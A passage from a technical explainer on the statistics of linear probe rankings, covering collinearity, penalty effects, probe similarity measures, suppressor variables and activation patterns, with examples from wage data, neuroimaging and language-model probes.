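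*Factors Related to Wages in the Current Population Survey*, an analysis of the same data, reports a correlation of 0.98 between age and experience. That correlation alone would imply a variance inflation factor of about 25. DataScience+ calculated factors of 5,184 for experience, 4,646 for age and 231 for education. These are much higher because education accounts for nearly all the difference between age and experience.

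The factors would be infinite if every record fitted the formula exactly, so a few must deviate from it. The best prediction of experience from the other features has errors with a standard deviation of only 0.17 years, compared with 12.4 years for experience itself. Since the data are in whole years, errors of this size could come from one person whose experience is four years off the formula, or from sixteen people who are one year off. These few people provide almost all the information about the separate effects of age and experience.

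Scikit-learn plotted the age coefficient against the experience coefficient for each of the 25 probes from its repeated cross-validation, which used a negligible ridge penalty. The points fell into two groups, one with a positive coefficient for experience and a negative one for age, and the other with the signs reversed. Which group a probe fell into probably depended on whether the few unusual records were in its training data. Hardly anyone in the data differs from others in age but not in education and experience, so even the negative sign of the age coefficient discussed earlier is uncertain.

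Inflation also pushes uncertain features up the ranking. DataScience+ fitted an unpenalised regression to all 534 people. The table shows five of its ten coefficients, scaled by each feature's standard deviation. The last column shows the approximate effect of removing age, if we treat the formula for experience as exact.

| Feature | Scaled coefficient | Standard error | Without age |
|---|---|---|---|
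| Experience | 1.19 | 1.37 | 0.13 |
| Age | −1.00 | 1.30 | – |
| Education | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Sex | −0.11 | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| Union membership | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Experience and age rank first and second, although both coefficients are less than one standard error from zero. Sex ranks fourth, with a coefficient more than five standard errors from zero. Its variance inflation factor is 1.1, so the collinearity among the other three features barely affects it.

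The joint effect of age and experience is much clearer. Before scaling, their coefficients are −0.085 and 0.096 per year, each with a standard error of 0.111. They add up to 0.010, so someone who is one year older and has one more year of experience earns about 1% more. *Factors Related to Wages in the Current Population Survey* estimates an 11% increase for ten years of experience, with a 95% interval from 7% to 14%. An interval this narrow is possible only if the model leaves out age.

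scikit-learn also removed age and repeated the cross-validation. The coefficient of experience then varied much less and remained important in every probe. But it no longer describes experience at a fixed age, because an additional year of experience now brings an additional year of age with it. Removing experience instead of age would have made the coefficient of age look just as solid. The stability of the remaining coefficient is thus no evidence that the researcher kept the right feature.

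The tutorial then kept both features and tried stronger penalties. With a ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation, both coefficients became positive, smaller and more stable, and the predictions were about as good as before. A lasso probe suppressed one of the two features, but the coefficients of both still varied a lot from fold to fold. Both penalties select among sets of coefficients that fit the data almost equally well, but neither adds information about which feature matters more.

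### Joint effects in larger groups

Like the sum of two coefficients, the average coefficient of a larger group of strongly correlated features can be estimated precisely even when the individual coefficients cannot. Tsao (2018), in *Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable*, studied groups of q features that correlate strongly with each other but at most weakly with the rest of the model. As the correlations within the group approach 1, the variance of each coefficient grows without limit, but the variance of their average falls towards 1/q of its value for uncorrelated features, or a tenth for a group of ten.

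Tsao illustrates this with a classic dataset on the heat that 13 samples of cement give off as they harden. Two of the ingredients have a correlation of 0.97 once the sign of one is reversed. Their coefficients are 27.5 and 8.4, with standard errors of 37 and 39, so we can't tell which is larger or even whether either is positive. The average of the two coefficients is 17.9, with a standard error of only 1.6.

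If two features have a strong negative correlation, the difference of their original coefficients is well determined but the sum is not, so the sign of one feature has to be reversed before their coefficients are averaged. The weights in the average matter too. For the other two ingredients in the cement data, which have a correlation of 0.82 after a similar sign change, the equal average has a standard error of 1.5. Weights of 0.45 and 0.55 raise it to 2.6, and putting all the weight on one feature, as a ranking of single features does, raises it to 14 or 16.

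Instability within a group of correlated features doesn't spread to features outside it. *Group least squares regression for linear models with strongly correlated predictor variables* (2018) reports 1,000 simulated fits with two strongly correlated pairs and two independent features. The coefficients of the four correlated features varied widely from fit to fit, but those of the independent features were accurate, as were suitable averages of the coefficients within each pair. A probe can therefore rank independent features reliably even when its ordering of correlated features is arbitrary.

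### When most directions are nearly flat

Network activations usually have many overlapping correlations. Suppose one neuron's activation always equals the sum of two others, x₃ = x₁ + x₂. Coefficients of (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (2, 2, −1) then give identical predictions on every input. The third neuron ranks last in the first and third cases and first in the second. No amount of data from the same network can show which ranking is right.

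A direction is flat if moving the coefficients along it changes none of the probe's predictions on the training data. Flat directions always exist when there are more features than training examples. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* probes a layer of Llama 3.3 70B that has 8,192 dimensions, with about 1,200 examples for most types of statement. In five-fold cross-validation, each probe trains on about 960 of these examples, which leaves more than 7,000 flat directions. Without a penalty, the training loss is the same at every point along a flat direction.

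Nearly flat directions cause almost as much trouble. If the data have standard deviation s along some direction, the probe's coefficient in that direction has a standard error of σ/(s√n). A coefficient is therefore a hundred times as uncertain in a direction with a hundredth of the standard deviation. The difference x₁ − x₂ in the two-feature case was such a direction. An individual neuron's coefficient usually depends on many directions, and its uncertainty comes mainly from the flattest ones.

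Effective dimensionality measures how many directions the data vary in substantially. A common formula is (Σλₖ)²/Σλₖ², where the λₖ are the variances along the data's principal axes, the perpendicular directions that successively capture as much variance as possible. If all d variances are equal, the result is d. For two features with a correlation of 0.95, it is 1.05, so they behave almost like a single feature. The data in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* had an effective dimensionality below 100 in an 8,192-dimensional space (the paper's appendix gives a looser bound of 200).

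Restricting a probe to the hundred most variable directions would make its coefficients more stable but could also remove the signal. In the same study, true and false statements overlapped along the directions with the most variance, so the probes had to use less variable directions to separate them.

A probe's predictions can be stable across folds even when its coefficients are uncertain. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes for 25 reasoning tasks on three layers of two language models, fitting each of the 150 probes once per held-out fold. In the layers they report in most detail, the median standard deviation of AUROC across folds was only 0.011. The coefficient vectors agreed less well. For the least similar pair of folds, the median cosine similarity was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, not far above the 0.75 that noise alone gives with five folds.

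They compared this with the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, for which the least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.99. The figure was the same for the probe's activation pattern, which is the Haufe transform from the brain-imaging studies. It multiplies the coefficient vector by the covariance matrix of the activations. This scales the vector in each direction by the data's variance there, so it nearly removes the flat directions in which the folds disagree. Both cosines may be high partly because a few coordinates have very large activations, which dominate an ordinary cosine.

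*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that solve puzzles such as mazes. Agreement between probe directions for the same target was only about 0.71 across random seeds, and several probes had unstable directions despite accuracies between 77.8% and 84.9%.

### Comparing probes by their outputs

The Mahalanobis cosine, mentioned earlier, gives flat directions little weight. Its formula is

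cos_Σ(w, v) = wᵀΣv / ( √(wᵀΣw) × √(vᵀΣv) )

Here w and v are the two coefficient vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations used to compare the probes. The numerator is the covariance between the probes' outputs (before any conversion to probabilities), and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the two outputs. Directions in which the activations don't vary don't affect it.

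Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.99. One probe gives them coefficients of 0.5 and −0.2, and another gives them −0.2 and 0.5. Both probes mostly respond to the neurons' shared activity, with a total coefficient of 0.3, and differ only in how they treat the small gap between the neurons' activations. Their Mahalanobis cosine is therefore 0.95, although their ordinary cosine of −0.69 makes them look nearly opposite.

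*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used this measure to study how well a probe trained on one kind of true and false statements works on another. For each pair of datasets, the researchers trained a probe on each and calculated the Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes, using the covariance of the second dataset. In a linear fit, this similarity predicted the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

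The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs of probes, whether or not the probe transferred. A probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, while one trained on sycophantic answers, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, reached only 0.60 on definitions. The cosine barely differed between these two cases. The probes' ridge penalty was very weak, so their coefficients could contain a lot of noise in the thousands of nearly flat directions.

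*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the test to three language models, several layers and 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. R² was 0.94 to 0.99 for the Mahalanobis cosine and 0.06 to 0.72 for the ordinary cosine.

The relation between the AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine is nearly a straight line because both rise and level off in a similar way as the classes' outputs become better separated. Let s be the distance between the two classes' mean outputs, divided by the standard deviation of the output within a class. If the outputs in each class are normally distributed and the classes are equally large, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the second probe separates its own classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). At s = 1 the AUROC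 is 0.76 and the cosine is 0.45; at s = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71.

Despite the high R² of 0.98, researchers can't use the cosine to forecast transfer without target data, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the target dataset. With such examples, they could measure the first probe's AUROC directly. The relation was also weaker when Ying and colleagues replaced the second probe with a simple difference of class means (R² = 0.79) and in simulations with unequal classes (R² = 0.84).

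### Why the order of single features stays open

A high Mahalanobis cosine between two probes doesn't make their rankings reliable, because it compares whole probes, not individual coefficients. In the example with coefficients of 0.5 and −0.2, the probes' outputs had a correlation of 0.95, but the probes ranked different neurons first and gave each neuron opposite signs. The more closely two such probes' predictions agree, the less we can use those predictions to decide which set of coefficients to trust.

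Scaling the features doesn't help either. Ying and colleagues tested a version of the Mahalanobis cosine that uses each feature's variance but ignores the correlations between features. This version is the same as the ordinary cosine between two probes' scaled coefficients, which are what a ranking uses. Its R² was 0.44 in the main truthfulness test and 0.002 on the general language tasks, compared with 0.98 and 0.94 for the full Mahalanobis cosine. Scaled coefficients leave out the correlations needed to tell whether two probes behave alike.

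The Haufe transform can give each feature a more stable score without making the order of the features more stable. In the two-feature example with true coefficients of 0.20 and 0.10, the scores would be 0.295 and 0.290, each with a standard error of about 0.03. Both are clearly above zero and would look steady across folds. But the gap between them is 0.005 with a standard error of 0.010, so the scores are half a standard error apart, the same as the original coefficients.

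## How do ridge, lasso and elastic net penalties change the ranking?

Logistic probes on activations usually need a penalty. When a layer has about as many dimensions as labelled examples, or more, some set of coefficients often separates the training classes perfectly. Without a penalty, making those coefficients larger can then keep lowering the loss. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked six datasets on each of 28 layers and found perfect separation in 152 of 168 cases. A penalty keeps the coefficients finite, but each type favours different ones.

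### Identical copies

Suppose two features are identical and their coefficients sum to 0.6. Every way of splitting the 0.6 between them gives the same predictions, so only the penalty can favour one split over another.

| Coefficients | Lasso penalty, Σ\|w\| | Ridge penalty, Σw² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 and −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.68 |

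When a feature appears as m identical copies, ridge gives each copy 1/m of the total coefficient. The lasso penalty is the same for every way of splitting that total without opposite signs, so lasso has no unique solution. Elastic net combines the two penalties, and its ridge part makes the coefficients equal. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that identical features get identical coefficients under any strictly convex penalty, meaning one that is always smaller for the average of two different sets of coefficients than the average of the penalties for the two sets.

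*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many. If there are many, they all make the same predictions on the training data and have the same Σ|w|, and no feature's coefficient is positive in one solution and negative in another. But the solutions can select different features. In an example with five observations and ten features, one algorithm selected four features and another selected three.

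The lasso solution is unique with probability one if the features have a continuous distribution. This covers most neuron activations, but not binary features or autoencoder units that rarely fire. Two units that fire only on the same single training example become identical columns after scaling, and their ranking then depends on the software. Coordinate descent, a common lasso algorithm, updates one coefficient at a time, so if the two columns are adjacent, the first gets all the weight and the second stays at zero. This would happen in every fold that contains the example, so the two units would rank the same way in those folds only because of the column order.

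### Near-copies

Now suppose that the two features are only near-copies, with correlation ρ, and that there are n examples. Ridge regression multiplies the sum and the difference of their unpenalised coefficients by

n(1 + ρ)/(n(1 + ρ) + λ) for the sum, and n(1 − ρ)/(n(1 − ρ) + λ) for the difference.

In the earlier example, the true coefficients were 0.20 and 0.10, with ρ = 0.95 and 1,000 examples. A penalty of λ = 100 reduces the sum of the estimated coefficients by 5% and their difference by 67%. Each coefficient's standard error falls from 0.10 to 0.04, so both look much steadier, like the coefficients of age and experience in the wage data. But the penalty multiplies the sum and the difference by positive factors, so neither changes sign. The same feature ranks first as without a penalty, and the order is still wrong in 31% of new datasets.

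Lasso reduces the sum of two correlated features' coefficients but does not change their difference as long as both coefficients are positive. If the penalty lowers the coefficient of an uncorrelated feature by t, it lowers the sum by 2t/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two features. If the difference is larger than the reduced sum, the smaller coefficient becomes zero. Suppose both features have a true coefficient of 0.15, there are 1,000 examples, the unexplained part of the label has unit standard deviation, and t = 0.05. Lasso then drops one of the two features in about 58% of datasets when their correlation is 0.99, and in about 86% when it is 0.999. It keeps the feature with the larger covariance with the label in that sample. Because the true coefficients are equal, each feature is equally likely to be kept.

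Lasso also limits the length of the list. Zou and Hastie point out that when there are more features than examples, lasso selects no more features than there are examples. The Gemma probe described earlier used 128 sentences, so a lasso fit couldn't have listed more than 128 autoencoder units, even if more of them respond to the concept.

Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net to keep correlated features together. Their main result on grouping applies to two features whose coefficients have the same sign. If every feature is centred and scaled so that its squares add up to 1, and the label is centred, then

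|wᵢ − wⱼ| / Σ|y| ≤ (1/λ₂) × √(2(1 − ρ))

where λ₂ is the strength of the ridge part and Σ|y| adds up the absolute labels of all examples. The right-hand side falls to zero as the correlation approaches 1, so close copies get nearly equal coefficients. The bound is too loose to use as a number, however. For features of unit standard deviation with ρ = 0.95, λ₂ = 100 and 1,000 examples, it permits a gap of about 80.

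Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net for their neuron rankings because it groups correlated neurons. Tuning the balance between the two penalties may remove this grouping, as it did for the Gemma probe, where cross-validation selected pure lasso.

### Dilution

Splitting a coefficient among copies of a feature lowers the rank of each copy. Suppose three near-copies of one source of information have a total coefficient of 0.6, and a fourth, unrelated feature has a coefficient of 0.3. Ridge and elastic net give each copy about 0.2, so the fourth feature ranks first, although the source behind the copies explains four times as much of the label's variance. In general, copies of a source with total coefficient W rank below a feature with coefficient v when W is split evenly among more than W/v copies.

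Comparing folds would not reveal this. With 2,000 examples, correlations of 0.99 between the copies, unexplained variation with a standard deviation of 1, and a ridge penalty of λ = 200, the copies have coefficients of about 0.19 and the fourth feature has 0.27. The fourth feature would rank first in more than 99% of new datasets. Without a penalty, each copy's coefficient would have a standard error of 0.18, and one of the copies would usually rank first, though not always the same one. The top feature would often differ between folds, and a careful reader would notice that something was wrong. Ridge removes these differences and leaves a stable ranking in which the strongest source first appears in second place.

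Lasso often avoids dilution by assigning most of the 0.6 to one copy. That copy ranks first, but readers may wrongly conclude that the others, with coefficients at or near zero, carry no information. The data determine the sum of the three copies' coefficients well. Under the ridge penalty this sum is about 0.58, and using it in the ranking puts the source first again.

### Very strong ridge penalties

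As a ridge penalty grows, the ranking turns into a different one. Let X be the table of centred features, with one row per example, and y the centred labels. The ridge coefficients are

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

When λ is much larger than anything in XᵀX, the bracket is almost equal to λI, so w is approximately Xᵀy/λ. Each entry of Xᵀy is n times the covariance between one feature and the label. Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, point out that dividing by λ doesn't affect the order, so the limit is a ranking by marginal correlation with the label. For a label of 0 or 1 with a share π of positive examples,

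covariance = π(1 − π) × (mean in the positive class − mean in the negative class)

The factor π(1 − π) is the same for every feature, so a very strong ridge penalty ranks features by the difference between their class means. Logistic regression has the same limit if the penalty does not include the constant b.

The formula no longer contains the correlations between features, which made the original coefficients unstable, but the coefficients also no longer measure conditional association. In the earlier example, one neuron carries the label plus background noise and the other carries only the noise. If the noise varies as much as the label, the second neuron's coefficient is 71% as large as the first's without a penalty, 35% with λ = n and 6% with λ = 10n. The second neuron's marginal association with the label is zero, so it falls to the bottom of the ranking even though it helps the probe.

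Penalties in practice usually lie between the two extremes. Ridge multiplies the coefficient along a principal axis with variance v by nv/(nv + λ). When v is much larger than λ/n, the coefficient hardly changes and remains conditional. When v is much smaller, the factor is roughly nv/λ, as in the marginal limit. A ranking from a moderately penalised probe therefore mixes conditional and marginal association, in proportions that depend on λ and the layer.

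Fan and Lv first filter features by their marginal ranking, so that there are fewer features than examples when they fit a model. They warn that an unimportant feature can correlate strongly with the label because it correlates with important ones. *Ridge partial correlation screening for ultrahigh-dimensional data* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter that ranks features by partial correlations calculated with a ridge penalty. This filter doesn't need strong assumptions about the marginal correlations.

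### When lasso selects an irrelevant feature

Lasso is popular for finding the few features that matter, but with some correlations it selects wrong ones even with unlimited data. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when this happens. Call a feature relevant if its true coefficient isn't zero. For each irrelevant feature, fit a linear regression that predicts it from the relevant features. Add up the coefficients of this regression, reversing the sign of those that belong to relevant features with negative true coefficients. The irrepresentable condition requires the total to lie between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant feature. As a formula,

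|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ s| < 1

Here C₁₁ holds the covariances among the relevant features, and C₂₁ holds those between the irrelevant and relevant features. The vector s holds the signs of the relevant features' true coefficients. The inequality applies to each irrelevant feature separately.

If the absolute value of every total stays below 1 by some fixed margin, a lasso with a suitable penalty finds exactly the relevant features, with the right signs, with a probability that approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. If the absolute value of any total exceeds 1, no penalty achieves this.

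Zhao and Yu give an example with three features. The first two are uncorrelated and relevant, with coefficients of 2 and 3. The third is irrelevant, but it is made from the others:

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓ × noise

The total is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, so the condition fails. A combination of x₁ and x₂ that reproduces most of x₃ incurs 4/3 times the penalty of using x₃ itself. In the simulation with 1,000 examples, lasso selected x₃ first and never removed it. If the first coefficient is −2 instead of 2, the total is zero, and lasso with a suitable penalty drops x₃.

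The next table gives the coefficients that each penalty would produce in this example with unlimited data. The last column is the squared correlation between the probe's output and the label. Like the AUROC, this correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the coefficients.

| Penalty | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (irrelevant) | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.93 |
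| Lasso, t = 0.1 | 1.70 | 2.70 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Lasso, t = 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 0.91 |
| Lasso, t = 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 0.88 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1n | 1.19 | 2.10 | 1.04 | 0.92 |
| Ridge, λ = n | 0.64 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| Ridge, λ = 10n | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.90 |

Lasso gives the irrelevant feature x₃ a coefficient of 3t, which is nonzero under even the weakest penalty. x₃ overtakes x₁ at t = 1/3 and ranks first from t = 1/2. Ridge also ranks x₃ first when the penalty is strong enough, because x₃ has the largest covariance with the label. Since the data are unlimited, every fold would produce the same ranking.

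The condition is hard to meet when many features are relevant. Zhao and Yu show that it holds if all correlations between features stay below 1/(2q − 1) by some margin, where q is the number of relevant features. For ten relevant features, this limit is about 0.05. They also tested the condition on random covariance matrices. With 32 features, it held for 83% of the matrices when four features were relevant and 1.3% when 16 were. With 256 features, it held for 19.5% when 32 were relevant and for none when 64 or more were.

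The condition is stricter than necessary for rankings. It concerns which coefficients are exactly zero, and a lasso can still rank the relevant features first when the condition fails, as in the table at t = 0.1. The condition also assumes that only some features have nonzero true coefficients, which may not be true of neurons if almost all of them carry a little of the information.

### Why tuning for prediction doesn't fix the ranking

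Researchers usually choose λ by held-out score, which is a poor guide to the ranking. In the table, the irrelevant feature moves from last place to first while the squared correlation falls only from 0.93 to 0.90 under ridge. With a small validation set, chance could easily hide a difference of that size.

Even with uncorrelated features, the lasso penalty that predicts best is too weak to exclude the irrelevant ones. Zhao and Yu cite a proof by Leng and colleagues (2004) that, in this case, the lasso with the most accurate coefficients doesn't reliably select the right features. Lasso lowers all large coefficients by the same amount, so a penalty strong enough to remove every irrelevant feature also shrinks the coefficients of the relevant ones a lot, which hurts the predictions.

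Suppose that five of 500 uncorrelated features have a coefficient of 0.30, the rest have zero, and there are 2,000 examples. The lasso predicts best when it shrinks each coefficient by about 0.03, or two standard errors. It then keeps the five relevant features and about 25 irrelevant ones. Doubling the penalty would exclude every irrelevant feature in about 95% of datasets, but R² would drop from 0.44 to 0.43, so tuning by R² would favour the longer list. The five relevant features still rank at the top, but it would be a mistake to treat all 30 selected features as findings. Stability selection, mentioned earlier, doesn't rely on one tuned fit.

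### RAPTOR and the stability of a direction

Tuning can still make a probe's overall direction more stable. Gao and colleagues' method, RAPTOR, tunes the ridge penalty of a logistic probe separately for each layer. It scales the features using the training data, tries 100 penalties from strong to weak, and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy, choosing the strongest if several tie. It then refits the probe on the training and validation data together and converts the coefficients back to the original units. The resulting vector is used for steering, which means adding it to a model's activations to change the model's output.

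To measure stability, Gao and colleagues refitted each probe 20 times, leaving out 20% of the training data each time, and averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of coefficient vectors. They did this for every layer of three language models on six datasets, which gives 18 combinations of model and dataset. They compared RAPTOR with four alternatives:

- the difference between the two class means (contrastive activation addition, or CAA)
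- GCS, which also relies on averaging
- a ridge probe with a fixed penalty
- xRFM, a nonlinear method

The stability figures below are medians over the 18 combinations, after averaging over layers. Accuracy is measured at the layer that did best on validation data, then averaged over the same six datasets and six models.

| Method | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 0.99 | 82.7% |
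| GCS | 0.95 | 84.9% |
| RAPTOR | 0.90 | 86.6% |
| Ridge with fixed penalty | 0.81 | 83.6% |
| xRFM | 0.70 | 86.4% |

RAPTOR was more stable than the fixed penalty in 15 of the 18 combinations and more accurate on average, so tuning the penalty for prediction usually made the direction more stable too. Gao and colleagues call the stability comparison descriptive because they couldn't confirm that all methods used the same subsamples, and because they measured xRFM's directions on scaled features but the other methods' directions in original units.

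The difference of class means is the most stable method, with a score of 0.99, but also the least accurate. Ridge approaches this direction as the penalty grows without limit, provided the features aren't rescaled. The score therefore measures the stability of a marginal ranking, which considers each feature separately.

Noise alone gives a cosine similarity of about 0.80 between probes trained on random 80% subsets, so the other figures are weaker evidence of stability than they appear. This baseline is only a rough guide for penalised probes with so many features. By this standard, the fixed penalty's 0.81 is hardly better than noise, and RAPTOR's 0.90 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.5 between probes trained on separate data.

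Gao and colleagues also explain in theory how the penalty affects stability. They split a probe's coefficient vector into a part of length α along the true direction and a part of length σ perpendicular to it. The cosine similarity of two probes from independent data then has the same form as in the earlier formula, signal divided by signal plus noise:

α² / (α² + σ²)

The penalty changes both lengths, so an intermediate strength can be optimal. But the theory assumes uncorrelated features of equal variance, for which marginal and conditional associations coincide. Dilution and the drift towards a marginal ranking both come from correlations, so the theory can't show either.

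A stable direction is a weaker result than a stable order of features. If the coefficients of about 5,000 features are normally distributed, two probes with a cosine similarity of 0.90 would typically share only about four of their top ten features. Steering can still work in this case because it uses the whole vector. The cosine is also computed from coefficients in original units, whereas a ranking uses scaled coefficients. RAPTOR divides each scaled coefficient by the feature's standard deviation, so features that hardly vary can dominate the cosine while ranking low.

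## Can a ranking be stable and still mislead?

With enough data, a probe can give the same ranking in every fold and in every new sample, and still give top ranks to features that have nothing to do with the label. This happens when the probe uses a feature to cancel noise, or when the label always occurs with some other property in the dataset.

### A noise feature with a large coefficient

Earlier sections used an example in which one neuron carries the label plus background noise and another carries only the noise. It goes back to Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, who had recordings of brain activity in mind. Feature 1 picks up the brain response s that researchers want to detect, together with a strong disturbance d such as the heartbeat. Feature 2 picks up only the disturbance:

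x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Subtracting the second feature from the first leaves exactly s, so the best linear probe has coefficients of 1 and −1. Every fold gives these same values, so their standard deviation across folds is zero, yet feature 2 alone predicts the label no better than chance.

Scaling changes this only slightly if the disturbance is strong. If s has a variance of 1 and d a variance of 9, the scaled coefficients are 3.16 and −3.00. With two features, the noise feature always ranks second after scaling, but with more features it can rank first. Suppose the label and the background noise both have unit standard deviation. Four neurons each carry the label, the background noise and their own noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a fifth carries only the background noise. The best probe averages the first four and subtracts the fifth. Its scaled coefficients are 0.35 for each of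 the four and −0.94 for the fifth. With 1,000 examples, the standard errors are about 0.02 or less, so the only neuron unrelated to the label will rank first in practically every fold and every new dataset.

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes it as a feature that has no marginal association with the label but does have a conditional one, which a model can use to improve its predictions.

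Haufe and colleagues also simulated a larger case with 64 features arranged in a grid. Two patches of the grid carried the label. A disturbance six times as strong overlapped one of them and covered a third patch, where the label was absent. They fitted logistic probes to 100 datasets of 1,000 examples, each with different correlations in the remaining noise. The probes gave the third patch large, mostly negative coefficients that were highly stable across datasets. Penalties only partly fixed this, raising the correlation between the coefficients and the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.65 with lasso and 0.76 with ridge.

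Replacing the coefficients with a more elaborate explanation method may not help either. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that several popular methods, including gradient-based ones, reduce to the coefficient vector when the model is linear. In a benchmark with known answers, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many explanation methods performed poorly when suppressors were present. But that benchmark counts a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so it treats any importance given to a suppressor as an error. A large coefficient for the noise feature is correct if the goal is to know which inputs the probe needs.

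### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to reverse the model and describe each feature as a function of the probe's output, ŷ. Here ŷ is the output before any conversion to a probability, and we assume that ŷ and all features have a mean of zero.

1. Split each feature into a part proportional to the output and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it: xⱼ = aⱼŷ + eⱼ.
2. Multiply both sides by ŷ and average over the examples. The remainder drops out, which leaves Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) = aⱼ Var(ŷ).
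3. Solve for aⱼ:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

The values aⱼ form the activation pattern, which is the Haufe transform from the brain-imaging studies. Var(ŷ) is the same for every feature, so the features can be ranked by their covariances with ŷ alone. These covariances are the entries of Σw, where Σ is the features' covariance matrix and w is the coefficient vector.

In the two-feature example, the output is s, so the covariances are Var(s) = 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. Multiplying Σ, whose rows are (10, 9) and (9, 9), by the coefficients (1, −1) gives the same result, (1, 0). In the five-neuron example, the covariances are 1 for each of the four informative neurons and 0 for the fifth. In the 64-feature simulation, the activation patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern, whichever penalty the probe used.

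A feature's entry in an activation pattern measures how the feature varies with the predicted label, which can differ from how much the probe needs it. Feature 2 in the first example has an entry of zero, but removing it would lower R² from 1 to 0.1. A near-copy of a useful feature, on the other hand, has a large entry even if the probe would predict just as well without it.

For linear regression without a penalty, the pattern gives a marginal ranking. The coefficients are w = Σ⁻¹Cov(x, y), so Σw equals Cov(x, y), the covariance of each feature with the true label, which can be calculated without training a probe. For penalised or logistic probes the equality is approximate, but it can be very close. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the two for their 150 probes of language models and found a median cosine similarity of 0.99 between the activation pattern and the difference of the class means.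 The median cosine similarity between the coefficient vectors and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A few dimensions with large activations may again dominate these cosines, but the gap suggests that rankings by coefficient and by pattern could differ a great deal in real models.

An inaccurate probe also gives a misleading pattern. Suppose a penalty changes the coefficients in the two-feature example from (1, −1) to (1, −0.8). The output becomes s + 0.2d, which still has a squared correlation of 0.74 with the label. But the features' covariances with this output are 2.8 and 1.8, so the noise feature seems to carry a lot of information, even though its covariance with the label is zero. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking the probe's predictive accuracy before interpreting its pattern. Where the label is available, its covariance with each feature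 is a useful cross-check.

Scaling also affects the ranking. If all features have unit standard deviation, ranking by covariance is the same as ranking by correlation, which lowers the rank of features that contain the label along with a lot of noise. In the simulation, each feature's covariance with the label recovered the true pattern as well as the activation patterns did, but the correlation scored only 0.87 because it was low wherever the disturbance overlapped the label. However, covariance in original units can favour features with large values that are only weakly related to the label, so the extreme coordinates of a transformer's residual stream could rank high.

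### How often do noise features rank high?

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that these examples were special cases in which the disturbance was much stronger than the response. They instead used real background activity, recorded from electrodes implanted in the brain of one resting epilepsy patient. They cut the recording into 116 trials, assigned each to one of two made-up conditions, and added an artificial response to the trials of one condition. The response appeared on anywhere from 2 to all 38 channels, and its strength ranged from 1 to 8 times the standard deviation of the averaged background.

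Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda trained two kinds of linear classifier with ten-fold cross-validation and ranked the channels by their contribution, averaged over the folds. Channels without a response seldom reached the top ten, and they ranked above channels with one only when the response was weak. The researchers concluded that the weights can sometimes be a reliable guide to where the conditions differ. When the response was more than four times the background, marginal tests, which test each channel separately, wrongly flagged some channels that had no response.

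This doesn't contradict the earlier results. In the two-feature example, the scaled coefficient of the noise feature, relative to that of feature 1, is

SD(d) / √(Var(s) + Var(d))

This is 95% when the disturbance's standard deviation is three times the response's, 71% when the two are equal, and 24% when the disturbance's is a quarter of the response's. A noise feature is therefore much less likely to rank high when the features clearly reflect the label.

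The simulation also had several conditions that made false positives less likely. The top ten included more than a quarter of the 38 channels, and if 30 channels have a response, even a random ranking would put only about two noise channels in the top ten. The ranking also combined the 1,001 time points the classifiers used from each channel into one score, so the results are less informative about single features. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda note that they didn't vary the correlations between channels, which determine how useful a noise channel is for cancelling, and that it is hard to tell which of their simulated cases a real dataset resembles.

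### Labels that come with a confound

A confound is a property that accompanies the label in the dataset, so unlike a suppressor, it has a marginal association with the label. If the network's activations also encode that property, the probe can use it to predict the label, and the problem won't be visible in activation patterns.

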